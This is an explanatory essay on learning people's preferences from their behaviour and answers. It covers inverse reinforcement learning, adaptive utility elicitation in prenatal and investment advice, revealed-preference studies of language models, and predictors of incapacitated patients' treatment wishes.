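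Suppose Ana walks to work through a park every morning, although the road is shorter. A reward for being among trees would explain her route, and so would a penalty for being near traffic or a reward for reaching the coffee kiosk at the far gate. A reward of zero everywhere would also explain it, because every route would then earn the same total and none would be better than hers. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a zero reward fits any behaviour.

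They suggested choosing, from the reward functions that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, and preferring small rewards to large ones. These criteria exclude the zero reward, but they are the researchers' way of breaking ties, not something learned about Ana. They may not help the researchers decide between the trees and the kiosk, and the difference would matter if the kiosk closed.

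### Telling preferences from mistakes

Ana might also take the park because she wrongly thinks it is quicker. A program that assumes she never makes mistakes will then infer that she loves trees. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate a person's errors from her rewards, so the program can't solve this problem by learning both just from what she does. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divides an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which describes how the person turns rewards into actions.

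Any behaviour fits many combinations of what a person wants and how she chooses. Ana may want to go through the park and be perfectly good at getting what she wants, she may want to avoid the park and always choose the route that suits her least, or she may want nothing and walk by habit. In all three cases she would take the same steps every morning and act the same way in any other situation, so observing more of her behaviour can't show which is true. A program that tried to help her would need to distinguish these cases, because what pleases her in the first is the worst thing it could do for her in the second.

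Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the strange pairs. They are almost as simple as any explanation that fits, since turning a perfect planner into a perfectly bad one takes little more than a minus sign. A realistic account of a person with ordinary weaknesses is probably more complicated than any of them.

When we interpret other people, we assume that they generally try to avoid pain, and that someone who complains about her route probably dislikes it. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's view, since they claim only that such assumptions are needed and that observed behaviour doesn't supply them. Asking Ana what she wants is a sensible way to find out, but her answer is also behaviour, and treating it as evidence of what she wants requires assuming that she is trying to tell the truth.

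Psychology can supply some of the assumptions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models how people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. It assumes that a person first simplifies each fact about the patients and then combines the results. For instance, she might note only whether a patient has any dependants, and then count how many facts favour each patient. The resulting models predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models.

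Suppose a participant treats a parent of one child and a parent of four alike. She may believe that the extra children give the parent no stronger claim, or she may just be saving effort. A model can reproduce her choices exactly in either case, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a hospital should copy her habit or correct it.

### Knowing enough for one decision

A hospital seldom needs to know everything about a person's utilities. The range from 0.93 to 0.96 that Ana's past choices allow is narrow enough to settle what she should do about either version of the operation. Similarly, an acquaintance of the woman with the paralysed husband might be sure that a dollar would be worth between one and three times as much to her if he recovered as if he did not. Her indifference about the insurance would then put her probability that he will recover between 0.75 and 0.90. These conclusions depend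 on modest assumptions that people who know Ana or the wife could judge.

Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), analyse a case in which an observer has to find only one number. They call the task inverse decision theory. An emergency room doctor decides whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one incurs a loss of *c*, and failing to treat a patient who is incurs a loss of 1 − *c*. The threshold for accepting a hypothesis, *A* / (*A* + *R*), is then *c* / (*c* + 1 − *c*) = *c*. The doctor should therefore treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*, and an observer can look for the probability at which she starts treating.

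Her choices in hard cases reveal more about her preferences than her choices in easy ones. Suppose she treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is 0.25 or 0.40 and sends home those at 0.10 or 0.19. Then *c* is between 0.19 and 0.25, so she considers a missed heart attack between 3 and 4.3 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If every patient were certainly having a heart attack or certainly not, she would treat the first group and send home the second however bad she considered each mistake, and *c* could be anything between 0 and 1.

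The number of decisions the observer needs is roughly proportional to

1 / (*d* × *e*)

where *e* is the error he will tolerate in his estimate of *c*, and *d* measures how densely the cases are packed around *c*. Halving the error doubles the number of decisions, and so does halving the density of borderline patients.

The method also works for some kinds of irrationality. If the doctor ignores certain test results but otherwise minimises her expected loss, and the observer knows which results she ignores, he can still find *c*. If he knows only that she ignores something, he can find *c* under further conditions.

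This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell make assumptions that behaviour can't establish. They assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes both the zero reward and a doctor who wants to be wrong. They also generally assume that the doctor and the observer know the true probabilities. Suppose the doctor thinks heart attacks are twice as likely as they are, and treats patients when she puts the probability at 0.40 or more. An observer with accurate figures sees her treat patients whose probability is 0.20 or more. He infers that she considers a missed heart attack 4 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, but she considers it only 1.5 times as bad.

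### Predicting choices in a new environment

A utility function that fits all of someone's past choices can make bad predictions when circumstances change. Suppose a man prefers a certain 50 pounds to an even chance of 100 pounds or nothing. If 100 pounds has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, his utility for 50 pounds could be 0.6 or 0.8. If the chance of winning 100 pounds rose to 0.7, he should take the gamble with a utility of 0.6 for 50 pounds, but refuse it with a utility of 0.8.

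In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove similar results for people who make a series of decisions. They assume that the observer already knows the rewards, such as sums of money, and wants to learn the person's attitude to risk. Two utility functions can both fit the person's behaviour in one environment but have no best policy in common in another, even if only the probabilities or only the rewards differ. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost ideal under one function can be much worse under the other, so a program that imitates someone by maximising the wrong function may serve her badly.

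These theorems prove that such failures are possible, not that they are common, and observing the person in several environments makes them less likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer who knew every best policy in every possible environment could identify the utility function exactly. Nobody could collect that much data, but each new environment can rule out some candidate utility functions. An analyst who adjusts the odds of a standard gamble is deliberately creating new environments, and can learn from a few questions what years of observation might not reveal.

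The observer also has to identify which circumstances affect the person's choices. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each stage of a small decision problem with money as the reward. Ten of them made choices that depended on how much they had already won. The sample is tiny, but the behaviour is familiar. Someone who is sure of 1,000 euros may risk a further 50 for a chance of 150, but refuse the same risk if they have won nothing. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that choices depend only on the current situation, so they would give wrong results for such a person.

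### Language models as decision makers

Researchers have begun to use the same methods to find out language models' goals. They can ask a model thousands of questions, changing one thing at a time, which they could not do with Ana.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models medical cases and asked them to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Separately, they asked each model for the probability that the patient had the disease, because a decision alone reveals little about how a model weighs mistakes. If a model gives the disease a probability of 0.3 and diagnoses it rather than ruling it out, it is acting as if a missed case were at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it makes the same diagnosis at a probability of 0.6, it could be treating a missed case as less bad than a false alarm.

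The team then estimated the relative penalties for missed cases, false alarms and deferrals that best explained each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness. They also asked each model to state its own penalties. The table shows the percentage of each model's decisions that each set of penalties would have produced, given the model's probabilities.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after the team put the model's own probability in the prompt |
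|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

The models' statements predicted their decisions poorly. Comparing the stated costs with the fitted ones is a little unfair, because the team chose the fitted costs to match the decisions but had to take the stated costs as given. High consistency can also be easy to achieve. In some settings a model deferred almost every time, and a low fitted cost for deferral is enough to explain that.

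Yamin and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they gave the models the correct probabilities. If a model's beliefs and costs were separate, this should have improved its beliefs without changing its costs. But predictions based on that assumption had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual benefit of the information. When the researchers let the costs change too, the correlation rose to 0.75. With a probability in the prompt, the models behaved as if the cost of deferring had risen. Costs that change when someone supplies a fact may not reliably predict what a model will do in a new situation.

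The method also assumes that a model bases its decisions on the probability it reports. The team added random errors to the reported probabilities and varied how they asked for them, and the fitted costs hardly changed. This suggests that noise and wording matter little, but the checks would not detect a model that consistently acted on higher probabilities than it reported, like the doctor who overestimates heart attacks.

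In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's fitted utilities predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. They asked seven models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving lives in one country or another, or adopting one of two policies. For each model and type of outcome, they fitted a utility function to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time on average, and never less than 88.9 percent.

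The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt stated that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model's fitted utility for that outcome was high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the results without being told which version had produced each one.

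If the high-utility outcomes had motivated the models more, the models should have worked harder for them. But the work they did for those outcomes won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, with a margin of error that includes 50. The preferred outcome didn't reliably improve quality in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, quality improved reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the more strongly worded prompt won 76.8 percent of the comparisons, so the models had room to improve and the judges could see the difference.

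An observer who had seen only the choices between outcomes would have modeled those choices very well but mispredicted the writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in such tests are not evidence that the outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. That seems right, but disbelief could also explain their result. A model that assigned no probability to the sponsor keeping its promise would write equally well for either outcome, however much it preferred one.

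In another of their experiments, the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. The models then wrote worse than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor, winning only 40.5 percent of the comparisons, so the promises had some effect. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and that training could lower the quality of the work whether or not a model expected the sponsor to pay. To distinguish indifference from disbelief, an experimenter would have to find out what probability each model assigned to the sponsor paying.

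## Predicting a person's utilities from other people's, and when to ask

A hospital that knows little about Ana's utilities may know a lot about other patients'. It could use their answers to make a first guess at hers, then decide which questions are still worth asking her.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) turned this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm treats a new patient's utilities as random variables, assigning probabilities to the values they might have. These probabilities describe the algorithm's uncertainty, and the patient herself may know perfectly well what she wants. The algorithm learns its starting probabilities, called a prior, from utilities already elicited from other people. It then asks the patient only questions whose answers could change its advice.

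They had prenatal testing in mind, a decision with 108 possible outcomes in their model. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013), a companion paper first presented in 2000, reports that analysts in this field elicited utilities for about ten outcomes an hour. At that rate, asking about all 108 outcomes would take nearly eleven hours. Practitioners also told the two researchers that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

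### What a question is worth

Suppose half of the patients with Ana's condition resemble her, with a utility of 0.95 for going untreated, and half resemble Ben, with 0.70. A new patient arrives, and the hospital doesn't know which kind she is. The expected utility is 0.90 if it operates and 0.825 if it doesn't, so without asking her, the hospital should operate.

If it asks first, the patients like Ana decline and get 0.95, while those like Ben accept and get 0.90. The average is

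0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.925

The question is therefore worth 0.925 − 0.90 = 0.025, a gain that decision analysts call the value of information. On a scale from death at 0 to full health at 1, this is as good as reducing a patient's risk of death by 2.5 percentage points, and few people would accept that much extra risk to avoid answering a question.

The value of the question depends on the mixture of patients. If only one in ten resembled Ana, it would be worth 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. It would be worth the most, 0.04, if eight in ten resembled her, because operating and not operating would then look equally good. For the improved operation, which has a 0.97 chance of success, the question is worth nothing because both kinds of patient should accept.

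The hospital can also learn a lot about a patient from a question without improving its decision. Suppose patients' utilities for the condition are spread evenly between 0.60 and 1, and an analyst asks whether a patient would rather stay as she is than take a treatment with an 80 percent chance of full health and a 20 percent chance of death. Half would stay as they are, so the answer rules out half of the possible utilities. But the utilities of those who would stay average 0.90, the same as the operation offers, so the hospital gains nothing by treating them differently from the others.

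If he offers a 90 percent chance instead, only a quarter of patients would stay as they are, but their utilities average 0.95. The question is worth 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. It is useful because the best treatment changes at 0.90. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the most valuable question about any outcome uses odds at which two strategies are equally good. The program can therefore check a limited number of odds instead of every number between 0 and 1.

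### The algorithm

The program repeats four steps:

1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, given what it currently believes about the patient's utilities.
2. It estimates how much utility she would lose, on average, if it stopped now. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, it recommends the strategy and stops.
3. Otherwise, it asks her the question with the highest value.
4. It revises its probabilities in the light of her answer and returns to the first step.

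A strategy is a complete plan, such as having a test and then deciding what to do about the result. The first step is easier than it looks, because expected utility is a weighted sum. The program can replace each unknown utility with its average and calculate as usual:

EU(*s*) = Σ p(*o* | *s*) × ū(*o*)

where ū(*o*) is the average of the utilities that outcome *o* might have for this patient.

For the second step, the program draws many utility functions from its current distribution. For each one, it finds the best strategy and calculates how much worse the recommended strategy would be for someone with that function. The average of these differences is the expected loss. In the example with equal numbers of each kind of patient, the operation is the best strategy for patients like Ben and 0.05 worse than the best strategy for patients like Ana, so the expected loss of recommending it is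 0.025. The program would recommend the operation without asking if its threshold were 0.03, but would ask if it were 0.01.

The questions are standard gambles with fixed odds, so the patient only has to answer yes or no. The program doesn't need an exact value for either utility, so it may follow a question about miscarriage with one about something else.

An answer about one outcome can also change the program's estimates for others. For instance, a woman's utilities for different outcomes that include a child with Down's syndrome are probably related. Chajewska and Koller show how to learn such relations from a database, even if some people in it didn't answer every question. Their method allows for several groups of people whose utilities follow different patterns.

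### The test on prenatal diagnosis

Chajewska and colleagues tested the algorithm on utilities that researchers had elicited from 51 pregnant women for an earlier study. The women were considering two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, both of which increase the risk of miscarriage. The team learned the prior from four fifths of the women, applied the algorithm to the rest, and rotated the groups until it had tested everyone. It repeated this for every possible maternal age, since the chance of an abnormality depends on the mother's age. The table gives the results for two thresholds, with ranges where the averages varied by age.

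| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The program usually overestimated the loss from stopping, so it tended to ask too many questions. The questions should have been fairly easy, because the odds in the first were on average 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent, and those in the third were still 0.13 away.

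The losses at the looser threshold are larger than they look. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998), which covers the same decision, sets the woman's own death at 0 and a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy at 1. On that scale, losing 0.04 is as bad as adding a 4 percent chance of death to an otherwise certain best outcome. The stricter threshold seems well worth about five extra questions.

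No woman used the program. The answers to its questions came from the utilities in the database, so nobody could misunderstand a question or change her mind. The utilities it was judged against were also uncertain. Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998) found that average utilities for the same state of health could differ by as much as 0.28 depending on the kind of question and how the analyst varied the numbers. If people form some of these preferences while answering, the program matched the results of one interview, and another interview might have given different results.

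According to Chajewska and colleagues, clinicians had often used one utility function for all patients because utilities were difficult to elicit, and this had led to the advice that every woman over 35 should have prenatal testing. Since the chance of an abnormality rises with age, a fixed age limit makes sense only if all women weigh a miscarriage against the birth of a child with Down's syndrome in roughly the same way. The team's analysis showed that women's attitudes to these two outcomes considerably influenced the best choice.

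### Grouping patients and planning several questions

The 1998 method sorted women into groups and gave everyone in a group the same advice. It defined the distance between two people as the average of what each would lose by following the other's best strategy. Ana would lose 0.05 by having Ben's operation, and Ben would lose 0.20 by declining it as Ana does, so the distance between them is 0.125. For the improved operation the distance is zero, because the same advice suits both. The method could put people with very different utilities in one group if the difference did not affect the decision.

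Each group was advised to follow the best strategy for one of its members, chosen so that the others would lose the least utility by following it. A new patient answered a few yes-or-no questions from a decision tree built by the program and received the advice for the group she reached. The later algorithm needed far fewer questions than this grouping method at both thresholds, and its loss was similar at the looser threshold and much smaller at the stricter one. Unlike the grouping method, it also had a stopping rule based on the quality of the advice.

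But the later algorithm evaluates each question as if it were the last. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example of how this can go wrong. There are seven outcomes, six of which can be pictured in a ring. A user loves two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, with utilities of about 0.95, and dislikes the other four, with utilities of about 0.05. The program isn't told which pair she loves. For each neighbouring pair, one option yields either outcome with equal probability. A seventh, safe option always yields the seventh outcome, which has a utility of about 0.75 for her.

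If the program picks a risky option without asking anything, the expected utility is 0.35, so it should recommend the safe option, which has a utility of 0.75. Suppose it asks about one outcome and learns that she loves it. She must also love one of its two neighbours, but the answer doesn't reveal which. Choosing the option for one of these pairs yields 0.95 if the guess is right and 0.50 if it is wrong, an average of 0.725, which is still less than the safe option's 0.75. Since no single answer can change the recommendation, an algorithm that looks one question ahead gives every question a value of zero and never asks any.

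The program could find the right pair with at most three well-chosen questions, raising the expected utility to 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 per question here to represent the user's effort, so if she answered correctly, she would gain 0.20 and lose at most 0.06. His method accounts for such sequences of questions by treating the whole interview as one decision problem in which the user's utility function is hidden. At each point, the program can ask another question or end the interview with a recommendation. The method also allows for wrong answers, at a rate of 3 percent in the example.

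The calculations are hard, and Boutilier's first implementation relied on rough approximations. It generally asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones. He also points out that a seller could use such an interview to increase its own profit, which would give customers a reason to conceal their preferences.

### Adding a language model and a survey

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) applies the approach to investment advice. A language model talks to the client, while a separate program maintains 200 guesses about how much weight the client gives to considerations such as risk and fees. Each answer makes some guesses more probable and others less. The language model phrases the questions, converts free text into evidence about the weights, and suggests considerations that the program has left out.

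The prior comes from a national survey of American investors. A second program looks for patterns in the survey, such as a tendency for cryptocurrency owners to tolerate risk, and uses them to set the starting weights for a client with similar characteristics. Before any pattern affects a client, a developer reads it as an English sentence and can change or reject it, which nobody could do with the assumptions inside a language model.

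Unlike the earlier algorithms, GUIDE mainly chooses the question whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the client's ranking of all the investments. That answer may not improve the advice, since it might settle which of two bad portfolios is worse without changing which portfolio the program recommends.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE with 75 portfolios and five imaginary investors, running 50 conversations for each. They measured regret, the difference in utility between the investor's best portfolio and the recommended one. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five questions, GUIDE's was 0.038.

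They also tested simpler versions of GUIDE to see which parts helped. The table gives the percentage of the initial regret that each version removed per question, up to the point where it did best. In the first three versions, the only questions used to refine the weights were choices between two portfolios.

| Investor | No survey | With survey | With survey and new considerations | Full GUIDE |
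|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aggressive, young | 19.8 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 31.6 |
| Balanced, mid-career | 10.0 | 10.0 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| Conservative, retired | 9.6 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Interested in sustainability | 1.1 | 1.4 | 24.4 | 24.8 |
| Interested in global markets | 3.8 | 3.4 | 28.1 | 12.8 |

By this measure, the survey on its own made almost no difference, except that progress was slower for the retired investor. Most of the improvement came from letting the program discover new considerations during the conversation. The measure leaves out how good the first recommendation was, where a prior should help most. The version with both the survey and new considerations began with an average regret of 0.279, and the simpler versions began above 0.44, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the survey from that of the new considerations.

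The investors in these conversations were also simulated. Another language model played each one, using fixed weights hidden from GUIDE. The weights combined in a simple sum, as GUIDE assumes. Real investors may have less orderly preferences, and some may have no settled preferences. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

### Whether possible utilities share a scale

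All these methods except the 1998 one average over the utility functions a person might have. The average makes sense only if those functions are on the same scale, and a person's preferences don't determine their scale. Cyert and DeGroot's theory of learning one's own tastes had the same problem. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) points out that recommendations based on such averages depend on how the analyst represents each utility function.

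In the example with equal numbers of patients like Ana and like Ben, the choice of scale can reverse the decision. With death at 0 and full health at 1, the hospital should operate if it can't ask. But an analyst could equally well set the untreated condition at 0 and full health at 1. Death would then be −19 for Ana, because she finds it 19 times as far below her condition as full health is above it, and about −2.33 for Ben. The operation would have an expected utility of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × (−19) = −1 for Ana and about 0.67 for Ben. The average is about −0.17, which is lower than the 0 for not operating, so on this scale the hospital should not operate.

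| End points of the scale | Operation, for Ana | Operation, for Ben | Operation, average | Declining, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Death 0, full health 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.825 |
| Untreated condition 0, full health 1 | −1.00 | 0.67 | −0.17 | 0 |

Ana still prefers to decline and Ben still prefers the operation, but the hospital's best policy for a patient it knows nothing about has changed, because the second scale gives more weight to the difference between Ana's two options, relative to Ben's, than the first did.

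The 1998 paper follows common practice in putting the decision maker's own death at the bottom of the scale, presuming that it is "equally abysmal for everyone". The convention is reasonable, but no standard gamble can test the assumption behind it. A mother of young children and a woman of ninety might both rank death last and still differ in how much worse it is for them than full health. The same problem arises at the top of the scale, because a healthy baby may matter far more to some women than to others.

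In his 2002 paper, Boutilier suggests that readers troubled by this can think of the utilities as amounts of money, which gives them a common unit. But the hospital would then give more weight to patients who are willing to pay more, often because they are richer.

Avoiding probabilities doesn't help either. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, and select questions that reduce this loss. On the first scale, the largest loss is 0.05 if the hospital operates and 0.20 if it doesn't, so it should operate. On the second, the losses are 1 and 0.67, so it shouldn't. The method still requires comparing different patients' losses, even though it doesn't require knowing how common each kind of patient is.

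The choice of scale matters only while the program is uncertain which option a patient prefers and has to decide what to recommend or whether to ask more. Ana prefers to decline on every scale, so the problem disappears once the program has learned her preference. The program therefore has a reason to ask enough questions to establish which option the patient prefers, especially when different reasonable scales would lead to different advice.

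### Patients who are unlike the others

A program that relies on other people's utilities may give bad advice to someone unusual. Suppose one patient in a hundred resembles Ana, and the rest resemble Ben. If the program recommends the operation to everyone, patients like Ana lose 0.05, but the expected loss is only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. That is below any likely threshold, so the program won't ask. In the prenatal study, too, the average loss was at most 0.04 at the looser threshold, but the largest loss was 0.28.

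A lower threshold would help, and it may be easy to justify in medicine. The pathologist Nathwani put the price of a one-in-a-million risk of death at 20 dollars. At that price, a gain of 0.0005 is worth 10,000 dollars per patient, far more than it costs to ask one question.

But asking Ana may not be enough if the program expects some wrong answers. Suppose that patients of either kind give the wrong answer 3 percent of the time, as in Boutilier's example, and Ana correctly answers that she would rather keep her condition than take the operation's odds. The probability that someone who gives this answer really is like Ana is

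(0.01 × 0.97) / (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03) = 0.25

The program would still rate it three times as likely that she is like Ben and has made a mistake. It would estimate her utility for the condition at about 0.76 and recommend the operation she has just turned down.

This is correct as a prediction, for the same reason that a witness who reports a Blue cab in a city of mostly Green ones is probably mistaken. Unlike the witness, who can't look again, the program can ask Ana a second time. If she gives the same answer, and a first mistake doesn't make a second more likely, the probability that she belongs to the small minority rises to 0.91 and the program changes its advice. Even allowing for patients like Ben who answer wrongly twice, asking again whenever the first answer is surprising gains about 0.0003 per patient, or roughly 6,000 dollars at Nathwani's price. Almost everyone else would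 have to answer only once.

This works less well if people tend to repeat their mistakes, as a patient would if she misunderstood the word "risk" both times. The program could then show her its recommendation and explain its assumptions about her, so that she can object in her own words.

The prior can also be wrong about how rare a person's utilities are. The 51 women were all considering prenatal diagnosis, so the prior did not reflect women who would never consider it. Comparing a patient only with people in similar circumstances may give a better prior, but it leaves fewer people to learn from. Even with all 51 women in one group, Chajewska and colleagues had too little data to learn how utilities for different outcomes were related. GUIDE's survey was meant to provide a better starting point, but the system was tested on an aggressive young investor and a conservative retired one, both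 simulated. The test therefore shows little about how GUIDE would treat a cautious young client or a retired one who enjoys taking risks.

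## When an automated system may act on preferences it has inferred

Suppose a hospital's program makes a good prediction that Ana would decline the operation. The program could show the prediction to her surgeon, remind him to ask her, or cancel her booking. Evidence that is good enough to justify showing him the prediction may not be good enough to justify canceling the booking. The surgeon can ask Ana while she is awake, but if she is unconscious, someone has to act on a guess.

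### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* distinguishes two standards for surrogates: choosing what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgment) and choosing what most promotes the patient's well-being (best interests). *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should follow that decision. Better predictions can help only with the factual question.

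Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. Researchers asked patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time, across 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

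The review also found that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve surrogates' predictions, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers studies of cognitive impairment and gives a median accuracy of 71 percent. It lists two studies in which surrogates who had heard the patient's views predicted better.

These percentages can flatter the surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a drug that dissolves the clots behind some strokes. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "yes" for everyone would have done better. If patients and surrogates had answered independently, with 97.5 percent of each group saying yes, they would have agreed in 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1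 percent of cases. Kappa, a standard statistic, measures how much of the gap between that figure and perfect agreement the surrogates closed:

(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

The surrogates were right 76.5 percent of the time overall, but kappa ranged from only −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four scenarios. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is fair for some of the stroke scenarios, but too strong as a general claim if "chance" means a coin toss.

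### Predictors built from other people's answers

If many surrogates do little better than guessing the most common answer, a program that makes the same guess might do as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. These scenarios were probably easier than average, since the same surrogates were right 68 percent of the time overall in the review.

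In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people with similar characteristics to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

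*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working version, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were better than the person's own partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation, and the best accuracy was 70.6 percent. The comparison with partners is more informative than the percentage, because the models and partners were predicting the same people's answers.

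Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the more ambitious idea of further training a language model on material by or about one patient, such as emails, health records and structured interviews, to answer as the patient would have. They expect personal data to improve accuracy but haven't shown that it does, and they haven't yet finished and tested a prototype.

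*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) addresses a different question but gives some reason for caution. In its experiment, language models saw 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then had to predict that person's other decisions. The examples led to little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82 percent accuracy, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use. But these models only read the examples in a prompt, whereas Earp and colleagues propose retraining the model, which might work better.

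Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma for personalised predictors. If a patient's emails contain real evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors can read the emails. If they don't, the model will still produce a plausible answer, based at best on what people in general want. The second objection is hard to escape, and it is a reason to require a predictor to show the evidence for its predictions. The first is less convincing when the evidence consists of small hints in thousands of messages, which no relative at a bedside could read in full.

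### What an accurate prediction leaves open

Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.70 that an unconscious man would refuse resuscitation. If wrongly letting him die would be four times as bad as wrongly reviving him, his doctors should withhold treatment only when the probability of refusal is above 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80, so they should resuscitate him. A hospital that always follows the more likely answer treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and he might have strongly disagreed with that.

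Critics object that statistical predictors use the wrong kind of data. A man might refuse treatment because of his faith, or because he watched his father die slowly. If doctors withhold treatment because most people of his age and education would refuse it, they may do what he wanted without respecting him as someone who had reasons. The personalised predictor is partly a response to this objection, but some critics reply that a language model couldn't understand his reasons either.

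Earp and colleagues answer that we can respect a grandfather's wish to refuse treatment below a certain chance of recovery without knowing why he had it. They add that a model's output could include evidence for people to check, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. This is a good answer if respecting a patient's autonomy means giving him the treatment he would have chosen. It is a weaker answer to critics who think that others must also act on his reasons, because the stated reason may not be what produced the model's prediction.

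No surrogate can provide the certainty some critics want that a decision matches the patient's wishes, so Earp and colleagues are right to compare predictors with the relatives who now decide. We can't check either against the patient's actual wishes, because the patient can't answer, and even a patient who recovers may want something different by then. Wishes also change without any such crisis. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A perfect prediction of what Ana wanted last year could therefore be wrong about what she would want now.

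People also disagree about whose decision it is. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using predictors, and the other five said they would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. But a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. More accurate predictions could not settle this disagreement, because surrogates could accept a prediction as correct and still claim the right to overrule it.

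People can settle part of this question in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that patients could state, while they are well, whether they would want a surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. Other bioethicists suggest that a predictor could draft a patient's instructions for her to correct and sign. By signing, she would give doctors her permission, which a prediction cannot do. The draft might influence her, as an analyst's question can, so she should be able to write down her own view first.

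### The argument for letting her decide

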